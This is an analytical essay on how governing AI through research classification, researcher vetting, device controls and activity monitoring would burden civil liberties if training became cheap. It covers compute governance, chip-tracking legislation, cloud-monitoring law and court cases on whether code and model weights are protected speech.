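# Civil liberties costs of governing AI through knowledge, people and activity monitoring

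## Why cheap AI training moves control from chips to people

AI governance covers the laws, standards and agreements through which states and companies try to steer AI development. Proposals to restrain the most advanced systems mostly target hardware, because developers train those systems on thousands of specialised chips, which a government can find, count and withhold. Controlling chips requires little monitoring of most people, since customs officers can search for processors without reading anyone's research notes. If developers learned to train highly capable AI on a few machines, a state that still wanted control would have to target ideas, researchers and ordinary computers, which would conflict with civil liberties.

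### What training takes

A current AI system starts as a huge set of more or less random numbers, called model weights. A learning algorithm, the written procedure for training, repeatedly feeds the system examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The finished weights and the architecture, which determines how they combine, make up the working model. Developers need an algorithm, data, people skilled enough to make the process work, and computing power, or compute. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in 2022, using about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

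Compute governance means controlling AI through the chips and data centres it needs. The case for it starts from the fact that chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, whereas an algorithm fits on a few pages, data can be copied in seconds, and people carry what they know across borders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for this approach and acknowledges that access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder to restrict.

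*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a strict draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But the treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would keep raising what a permitted run can achieve.

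### How training could become cheap

The shift could happen gradually. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how fast latecomers can match an existing capability, and forecasts a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. After three years at the lower rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today, and at the higher rate, 8,000 times as much.

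There is good reason to discount such rates, at least for small operators, because the largest improvements help mainly at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose by a factor of about 21,400 for developers who kept scaling up, but only about 155 for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and models an extreme case in which even a leap in algorithms yields little until developers have the compute to exploit it.

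Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a hard cap on training runs would hold up better than advocates of a cap assumed, which weakens the case for banning and monitoring research. But the evidence mostly concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody has comparable measurements for the later stages, which have produced much of the recent improvement. Gradual progress does erode chip controls, but probably more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

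Training could also become cheap suddenly. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that large language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year with no human help. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different learning algorithm and takes the human brain as proof that one exists. On this view, the cortex looks like a fairly uniform learning machine. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets without any redesign. Nobody yet knows how it works, but Byrnes guesses that once somebody does, a single gaming graphics card will be roughly enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

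Byrnes's earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), gives the reasoning behind that guess. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, each passing between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes uses 1 because a synapse seems to do little more than simple logic. His estimate is therefore at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that a high-end gaming card from 2023 can perform.

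Byrnes then argues that the true requirement is far lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers would write the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run human-level AI at human speed, a few years after the method becomes widely known.

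Running a system takes much less computation than training one. Carlsmith's report illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, which played about five million games of Go in training. Byrnes again uses a human comparison, in which raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes roughly 20 times the brain activity of one year of that engineer's work. Extrapolating from language models gives a ratio of several hundred million, and Byrnes admits having no great explanation for the gap.

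The 2025 post puts the training requirement at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022, or around 2 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed quoted above, the gaming card would need more than seven years, rather than the many months Byrnes mentions. But Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which would finish in about three weeks. Under the MIRI treaty, that run would be far below the banned level of compute and just above the level that requires approval, and it would use fewer chips than anyone may own without telling an inspector.

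In a 2023 post, Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of actors could train AGI, and that knowing the location of every large data centre would help only slightly. AGI would then be ungovernable, Byrnes writes, without "extraordinary measures like totalitarian-level surveillance". Expensive training might not prevent this either, because someone will eventually leak the weights of a finished model, and adapting it takes far less compute than building one.

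### Reasons for doubt

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Byrnes first put the brain's store of knowledge at 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader brought up people who memorise thousands of books. A store near that limit would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory that the post assumed, but Byrnes kept the original odds. A commenter on the hardware post objected that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, while activity in the brain is sparse. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss one of the brain's tricks and make up for it with brute force, which would require more chips.

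The main objection is that AI would become powerful on large clusters before it became cheap to train. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a new method first arrives in a poor version, which would need an enormous cluster and which developers would probably combine with language models. Greenblatt expects that somebody with far more hardware will have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Governments would get a warning, and the first systems would be in buildings that inspectors can find.

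Byrnes has not changed his view. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) treats the history of language models as mild support for a sudden jump, but grants that the analogy is weak evidence. The direction of the industry counts somewhat against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research aids comparable to code editors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the leading AI companies were working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, though people still mattered to the process.

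Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument about what comes first, but the objection does not show that training will always require so much computing power. Even if the first, inefficient version needs a data centre, an efficient one may follow, and chip controls would then fail later instead of at once. For civil liberties, the useful question is therefore what a government would have to do, and to whom, to stop small groups that could train dangerous AI on hardware nobody can track.

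### Four controls that do without chips

People have begun to work out answers. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, and most of them have nothing to do with hardware. One reason is that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came out of experiments on fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing, a quantity that Scher calls effectively undetectable. Controls that work without tracking chips, or compute-independent controls, come in four kinds:

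- Classifying research. A law makes certain findings secret and punishes anyone who discloses them. In a milder form, which Scher includes, reviewers read papers in sensitive fields before publication.
- Vetting researchers. The state investigates people before it lets them near sensitive work, as it does for a security clearance, or it shuts out a whole group, such as foreign nationals. Scher would add interviews and perhaps lie detectors.
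- Controlling devices. The state restricts what a privately owned computer may run, or requires device scanning, in which software or hardware on the machine inspects its contents or activity and reports matches. Scher's version is narrower and puts monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations and researchers.
- Monitoring activity. Agencies watch communications, payments, hiring and chip rentals for signs of a hidden project. They can also pay informants and run sting operations.

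How many people these controls affect depends on how many can do the prohibited work. Scher's working estimate is that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, with a range of thousands to tens of millions. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research. Monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a person, but small models are easy to copy and can run on consumer hardware, so finding them would still involve searching people's own computers.

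### The rights at stake

Freedom of speech covers publishing research, and much of the dispute over AI will depend on whether a learning algorithm counts as speech, a tool, or both. Privacy protects homes, papers, devices and correspondence from unjustified search. Due process requires the state to give people notice, reasons and a neutral hearing before it punishes them or bars them from a job. Academic freedom is the freedom to choose a research question, work on it with others and publish the answer. European Union law explicitly protects academic freedom, while American courts protect it mostly as free speech.

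Formal bans cause only part of the harm. People also drop lawful work when they fear punishment or suspect that someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This effect is hard to measure because researchers can't easily count papers that were never written.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. If the state prosecutes an author after publication, the public can still read the work and judge whether it should have been kept secret. Prior restraint prevents this, so courts presume it unconstitutional and put a heavy burden on the government to justify it.

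For other laws that burden speech, American courts mainly use two tests. Strict scrutiny applies when a law targets speech for what it says. The government must show a compelling interest and use the means that restrict speech least, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law targets something else but still burdens speech. The government must show an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. A ban on papers about a certain training method would probably face strict scrutiny, while a rule on the sale of powerful computers would face intermediate scrutiny at most, even if it slowed the same research.

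European courts test whether a measure that limits a right is proportionate. The measure must have a basis in law, be suited to a legitimate aim, be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would achieve the aim, and not harm rights more than its benefits justify. A scanner on every laptop might catch offenders and still fail the necessity test if warrants against suspects would catch them too.

### Six questions for comparing controls

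These tests differ from country to country, and some of the controls have never come before a court. Six simpler questions can be applied to all of the controls.

1. How many people does the control reach? A clearance system reaches those who want certain jobs. A rule for owners of capable gaming cards reaches far more: buyers had taken about 130,000 of the model in Byrnes's calculation by early 2023.
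2. How sensitive is the material that officials see? A sales record reveals little, while a scan of someone's laptop may turn up medical letters and unfinished ideas.
3. Does the control act before or after a wrong? A penalty for leaking secrets falls on the leaker, but a licence requirement falls on everybody who wants to publish.
4. Can the person learn of it and contest it? A search warrant has a judge behind it and usually leaves the target with a document to challenge. Someone whose messages an intelligence agency reads may never find out.
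5. What does an error cost the innocent? If a screening test wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 blameless researchers, 300 people come under suspicion. Scher thinks that even an unreliable lie detector could usefully prompt further investigation, which is cheap for the investigator and possibly ruinous for a person who loses a post over it.
6. Can it be undone? A legislature can repeal a ban, but it cannot call back leaked private files or restore the years that a scientist spent shut out of a field. Publication is irreversible too, and governments have no better argument for acting early.

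## Chip-based controls as the baseline

Chip controls do well on most of these questions. They affect a few companies, officials mainly see sales records, and a legislature can repeal them without leaving anyone's private files in the wrong hands. Anyone proposing controls on ideas or people has to justify them against that standard. But chip controls are mild largely because training is expensive, and they would become much more intrusive if training were cheap.

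### Why chips are easier to govern than people

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors make the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that four properties of compute make it easy to control.

- Detectability. Training the largest systems takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. GPT-4 came out of the kind of data centre that probably draws over 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023.
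- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- Quantifiability. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs.
- A concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

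The paper rates compute high on all four properties. Algorithms rate low on detectability and excludability. Skilled people rate medium on most of them and low on quantifiability, since nobody has a good measure of talent. The paper also gives a moral reason for limiting controls on people, describing the governance of talent as "rightly limited by civil liberties", including privacy and freedom of association and thought, with a few contested exceptions such as visas.

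The paper is mostly about what would work, but it also supports the conclusion that chip controls intrude little on individual liberty. A chip rule operates through a handful of manufacturers, some cloud companies and perhaps a few dozen developers. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule confined to them doesn't affect phones and laptops. Researchers can still read, publish and work with whomever they like. When officials make a mistake, it usually delays a shipment to a company that can afford to go to court.

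Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance can still do harm. People now run much of their private, political and medical lives through computers, so records of computing can reveal a lot about them. A central store of such records would attract hackers, and so would a remote off-switch built into chips. They also warn that officials with power over computing could use that power to suppress dissent, and that companies might shape the rules to their own advantage. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

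The paper proposes five guardrails. Governments should exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing. They should use technology that reveals as little as possible, ideally a single bit showing whether a computation complied. They should impose controls in advance only where the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. They should review thresholds at least once a year, since a limit can become too strict as well as too loose. And they should pass statutes that contain safeguards such as limits on what regulators may request, judicial review and public reports.

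### What officials could learn from a cloud provider

Many developers rent chips instead of owning them, so a government that wants to know who is training which models would probably ask the cloud companies. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines whether the US Constitution would allow this. The answer depends mainly on what information the government asks for.

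Amazon, Microsoft and Google know who pays them, which chips each customer rents and for how long, but they often can't see what the customer is doing with the chips. All three let customers encrypt their data and hold their own keys. They also offer confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed-off part of the hardware so that the cloud company's staff can't read it.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered both kinds of information. Cloud companies would have had to report the names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses of foreign customers who trained large AI models. But the duty applied only to models with capabilities that could help in malicious cyber activity, and the draft didn't explain how a company should judge that, which is hard to do when the customer has encrypted the model.

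The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Officials generally conduct a search when they intrude on a person's actual and reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, a large exception, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person dials, because the caller passes them to the phone company. Lower courts have treated IP addresses and the address lines of emails the same way. Lu concludes that records of how much computing a customer bought and used would probably get no protection either.

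In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the exception by holding that police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from the phone company. It reasoned that owners don't share this information voluntarily in any meaningful sense, because people can hardly live without a phone and the phone reveals its location automatically. Lu argues that data and models stored in the cloud deserve similar protection because they are vast, they may include medical or financial records, and a customer who encrypts them has deliberately tried to keep them private.

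No court had settled the question when Lu wrote. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected from translation. Lu replies that anyone can learn a language, while a good encryption key is practically impossible to guess. Lu's description of encryption seems right to me, but courts may still prefer Kerr's analogy.

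*Carpenter* gives usage records less protection. Nobody has to rent thousands of chips to take part in modern life, and a customer who rents them does so by choice. The government could therefore probably collect usage records on every cloud customer in the country without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment limits how closely officials may examine a customer's work much more than it limits how many customers they may collect records on.

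The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private companies, but a company that searches on the government's behalf can become its agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. The 2024 cloud proposal similarly covered only training runs that a company knew about. A duty to inspect every customer's training runs would be much harder to defend.

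Lu finds the same divide under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. Courts would probably let the government demand plain facts, such as the length of a training run, but would more closely scrutinize a requirement to judge whether a model is dangerous. Lu thinks they would strike down a general order to build a way around encryption, because it would expose every customer to find a few. This last argument is less certain because it depends on how far courts treat code as speech.

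Lu advises limiting the scheme to usage figures and customer details, but acknowledges that giving regulators less information makes it less useful. Chip-hours are easy to count but only a rough guide to danger.

### Customer checks and chip tracking

Compute governance includes know-your-customer rules, modeled on those that require banks to verify who their customers are. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to write such rules for foreigners who rent enough computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. That much computing would have cost about five times the minimum of $100 million that Sastry and colleagues give, because their calculation is for a run the size of GPT-4's. No consumer or university lab could pay even the lower figure.

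President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Commerce proposal also rested on an order from Trump's first term, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers to deter hackers. Lu describes how customers can evade such checks by splitting a large job into small ones, hiding behind shell companies or buying accounts that someone else has already verified. To catch them, cloud companies would have to check smaller customers and compare records with one another, which would extend the scheme to many more people.

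Congress has focused on where chips go. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills were not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

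The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centres. That use would be hard to stop unless the data centres know who their customers are. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that exported chips "should be tagged so we can tell what country" they go to.

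Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as three ways to check where chips are under the Chip Security Act. The timing of a signal can show how far away a chip could be. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking.

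This kind of tracking is much less intrusive than the phone tracking that troubled the Court in *Carpenter*. A phone's movements show where its owner sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, while a data-centre chip sits in a rack. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 also applies only to chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrive, and calls for random inspections instead. A surprise inspection is a modest burden on a data centre, though it would be a serious intrusion if the chips were in somebody's home.

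### How cheaper training widens the net

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on how much computation the run requires. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if training uses 40% of its capacity. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the chip provides about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 7,900 chip-years, while a run of 10²² FLOP takes one chip about nine and a half months.

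The table extends this to the sizes in between. The costs are based on the price given by Sastry and colleagues, $5.60 per chip per hour. The last column gives the largest number of separate groups that could each finish a run in three months if the world had a million such chips, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chip-years | Chips needed for three months | Rental cost | Most groups that a million chips could supply |
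|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 32,000 | $390 million | 30 |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 3,200 | $39 million | 300 |
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 320 | $3.9 million | 3,000 |
| 10²³ | 7.9 | 32 | $390,000 | 30,000 |
| 10²² | 0.8 | 3 | $39,000 | 300,000 |

The actual number of groups would be smaller, because large companies own most of the chips. But a regulator has to watch everyone who could do a forbidden run, including the great majority who never will. That means a few dozen companies at 10²⁶ FLOP, but any small business, university department or well-paid hobbyist with $39,000 to spend at 10²² FLOP. A dozen of the gaming cards in Byrnes's calculation could also do a 10²² FLOP run in nine and a half months, if someone could make them work together efficiently, so a chip rule that covered those cards would have to cover gamers.

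Regulators would also have to look more closely at each person. Few customers need 7,900 chip-years for anything except training a very large AI model, so a regulator could learn most of what it needs to know from a bill for that amount. But an animation studio or a weather forecaster could run up a $39,000 bill. To tell them apart from a forbidden AI project, officials would have to investigate mostly innocent people and see what the computers were doing, which is the information with the best claim to constitutional protection.

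The timing is uncertain. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, going from 10²⁶ to 10²² operations would take a little over eight years. It could take longer for small operators, who benefit less from better algorithms, or no time at all if Byrnes is right about a sudden breakthrough. Governments have already set lower thresholds for special dangers. Biden's order required reports on models trained on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

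### Whether chip monitoring would spread anyway

Critics of compute governance think it endangers civil liberties even while training is expensive. Sastry and colleagues cite two of them, Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, on this danger and on the dangers of centralised power. On this view, a register of chips and a list of who rents them already make up a surveillance system, whatever its original purpose. Officials can extend that system to new customers or new offences far more easily than they could have built it. A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time without any change in the law, because as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies reach a limit that Congress meant for the largest ones.

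Recent events give this view some support. On 30 November 2026, before Congress had passed any of the three bills, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for US government audits. Those companies' customers had no say in this requirement, and software that reports a chip's location could later report more.

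Defenders of chip-based controls can reply that legislators can write limits on the controls into law, and that outsiders can check whether those limits hold. Outsiders can tell whether a rule covers gaming cards much more easily than they can tell whom an intelligence agency is watching. Annual reviews could raise a threshold as computing gets cheaper, so that it keeps applying only to the largest developers. Those developers would still build the most capable systems as long as more compute kept improving results, even as older capabilities spread to everyone else.

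This is a good answer to the claim that chip monitoring must grow, but it doesn't help much if a system that anyone can train cheaply is dangerous. A government would then have a strong reason to drop the exemption for consumer hardware, which is the safeguard that protects the most people. Sastry and colleagues accept that some risky capabilities will eventually be achievable on computers that nobody can govern. They suggest using the large, governable machines to prepare defences before then, and concede that governments may need to rely more on tools other than compute governance.

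## Encryption export cases and the right to publish learning algorithms

A government that can't control the machines used for AI can try to stop people from publishing learning algorithms. The United States once tried this with encryption software. Until the late 1990s it treated strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, as a munition, and required a licence to send encryption programs abroad. Officials counted posting a program on the internet as an export because foreigners could download it. Two academics and an engineer sued. Their cases, and later ones about DVDs, printable guns and TikTok, are the best guide to whether an American court would let the government suppress a learning algorithm.

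### Three lawsuits over encryption

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper describing it, along with its source code, the human-readable text of the program. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim to control the paper.

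The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, much like mathematical or musical notation. In December she struck down the licence requirement as a prior restraint. President Clinton had just moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce wrote similar rules, and Patel struck those down too in August 1997.

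In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling on narrower grounds. Krause (2026) sets out the panel's reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later appeals-court opinion about printable guns. The panel found that cryptographers use source code to state their hypotheses exactly and to check one another's work, so a licence requirement threatened scientific exchange. It didn't hold that all code is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge saw source code as a tool for building encryption machines, even if academics sometimes share it to show what they have built.

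Four months later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein attributes this to a settlement, but Krause describes the rehearing as moot, which fits the timing, since the government was loosening its rules.

Philip Karn, the engineer, was less successful in court. He had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department let anyone export the book but required a licence for a floppy disk with the same code on it. In March 1996 another trial judge, Charles Richey, upheld that distinction. Richey assumed that the code was speech. He held that officials were regulating it because it could hamper American intelligence gathering abroad, not because of the ideas it contained, and that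 the rule passed intermediate scrutiny. In 1997, after the rules had moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back without endorsing his reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But it thought the code's function mattered too, so it called for intermediate scrutiny. It returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules would pass.

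Of the three cases, only *Junger* left a standing appeals-court ruling on whether code is speech. That ruling binds only the federal courts in the appeals court's own region, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion has no legal force, and the trial-court rulings in *Bernstein* and *Karn* never bound other judges.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence, as long as they told the government where to find it. This removed the urgency of the dispute before it could reach the Supreme Court. Judge Patel dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003 because the government was no longer threatening him. The programmers got what they wanted mainly through a change of policy, which a later government could reverse.

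### Code in court since 2000

The Second Circuit considered whether code is speech in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. The court held that code one programmer shows another is speech, even if it is object code, because a skilled person can learn from it, but that commands to a computer are never speech. The law applied to Corley's program because it could unlock a disc, and the court didn't regard that ability as speech, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the restriction.

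Printable guns raised the same problem. In May 2013 Cody Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, posted files for making a plastic pistol. Three days later the State Department demanded their removal under the arms-export rules, according to *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020), an account by one of the company's lawyers. The company sued and failed to win a preliminary injunction. The Fifth Circuit majority relied on the risk to national security and didn't decide whether the files were speech. In 2018 the State Department agreed to a settlement that would have allowed publication, but a group of states persuaded a judge to block it. New Jersey then made it a crime to give unlicensed residents code that can program a 3D printer to make a gun.

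On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected the company's challenge to the New Jersey law. Krause, writing for the court, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that a challenger has to show that the law burdens an expressive use of it. Purely functional code gets no protection. Judges must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates, if anything. Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. She also borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

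The company had said too little about its files for the court to apply this test, and had turned down a chance to add details. The court therefore dismissed the case, and it is still unsettled whether the gun files are speech.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said it improved technology companies' chances of protection, if judges find their code expressive enough. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's request for Supreme Court review, argue that the ruling broke a 25-year consensus among appeals courts. They want courts to treat as speech any code that communicates, and to weigh its function only afterwards, when judging whether a restriction is justified. They also report that a trial court in Florida adopted the new test within about two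 weeks.

According to the docket of *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court asked New Jersey for a response, which the state filed on 25 November. As of early December, the justices had not yet said whether they would hear the case.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), a related conflict between speech and national security, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or have it shut out of the American market. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government's main justification, keeping the data of some 170 million American users from China, was unrelated to what people said on the app. The government didn't have to prove that China had already taken the data, only that it had reasonably predicted the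 risk.

The case suggests that judges will accept a government's prediction of danger from AI if the government isn't trying to suppress ideas. A government would have trouble meeting that condition if it banned publishing an algorithm.

### Four forms of the same discovery

Suppose a researcher finds the kind of learning algorithm Byrnes expects, one efficient enough to train a dangerous system on a few chips, and that Congress has banned its release. The researcher could release a paper, source code, a compiled program or trained weights.

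A ban on the paper would almost certainly get strict scrutiny, because the paper addresses human readers and the government would be banning it for what they might learn. If officials could block publication in advance, they would also have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours restrictions on dangerous AI, accepts that the First Amendment protects academic AI research, but says commercial research might get less protection.

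The government's best reply would be that the paper is a set of instructions. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, notes that courts have given the government more leeway to punish people who spread instructions for evading tax, making illegal drugs or arranging a murder. But those instructions were for committing particular crimes, and a new training method would have mostly lawful uses. Krause cites an older case brought by readers who fell seriously ill after relying on a book about mushrooms. The court compared aeronautical charts to a compass but treated the book as pure thought and expression. A paper on machine learning looks much more like the book than the charts.

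Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger* and *Corley*, to a ban on source code that targeted what the code does when run. Under the Third Circuit's test, the researcher would first have to show an expressive use, which should be easy for code that accompanies a paper so that others can check the results. The government's reasons for the ban could still lead a court to apply strict scrutiny. In *Corley*, the film studios feared that people would run the program, but a government trying to contain a learning algorithm would also fear that people would read the code, understand the method and write their own version. If the feared harm depends on readers understanding the code, it is hard to claim that the ban is unrelated to ideas.

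The compiled program has a weaker claim to protection, since few people read object code. The Third Circuit would probably leave it unprotected unless the researcher could show that people were using it to communicate. *Corley* would support intermediate scrutiny where programmers exchange object code to learn from it. The Ninth Circuit panel had no evidence of how people use object code and left open whether it is speech, although Mark and Scher count the court as having denied that it is. Banning only the compiled program would achieve little, because anyone with the source code could compile it again.

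The trained weights are the most disputed of the four. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and might well find that the weights are not speech.

### The argument over weights

Rozenshtein thinks source code differs from weights because people use source code to explain ideas to one another. Even an expert can't understand weights by reading them, and their main use is to tell a computer what to do. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher also think weights are probably not protected and training algorithms probably are, since engineers write, discuss and refine them as text.

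This position doesn't fully account for people's interest in using models. Rozenshtein admits that the government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code, and that restricting weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He answers that most people use AI models through the cloud and don't need the weights. But cloud access doesn't help someone whose work is too private to send to a company, or a researcher who needs the weights to study how the model works.

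Mark and Scher compare AI software to a skyscraper. The functional parts of a skyscraper's structural plans are unprotected, even though architects and masons use the plans to communicate. By the same reasoning, training algorithms would also be unprotected, which contradicts Mark and Scher's conclusion.

Paradis reaches nearly the opposite result. He would apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on the weights of language models, and usually only intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on algorithms. Developers choose the text that a model learns from, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is expressive. Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. He thinks weights can be protected even though nobody can read them, because a digital photograph is also just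 numbers until software decodes it.

Paradis's argument is weakest where it compares model weights to a photograph. A photograph's file decodes to one picture, which the photographer wants people to see, whereas the same weights can produce any number of contradictory texts. Paradis concedes the difference but says that existing law doesn't make protection depend on it. His argument also covers only models trained on speech, so it wouldn't protect the weights of an algorithm that learned mostly by acting in the world, as an animal does.

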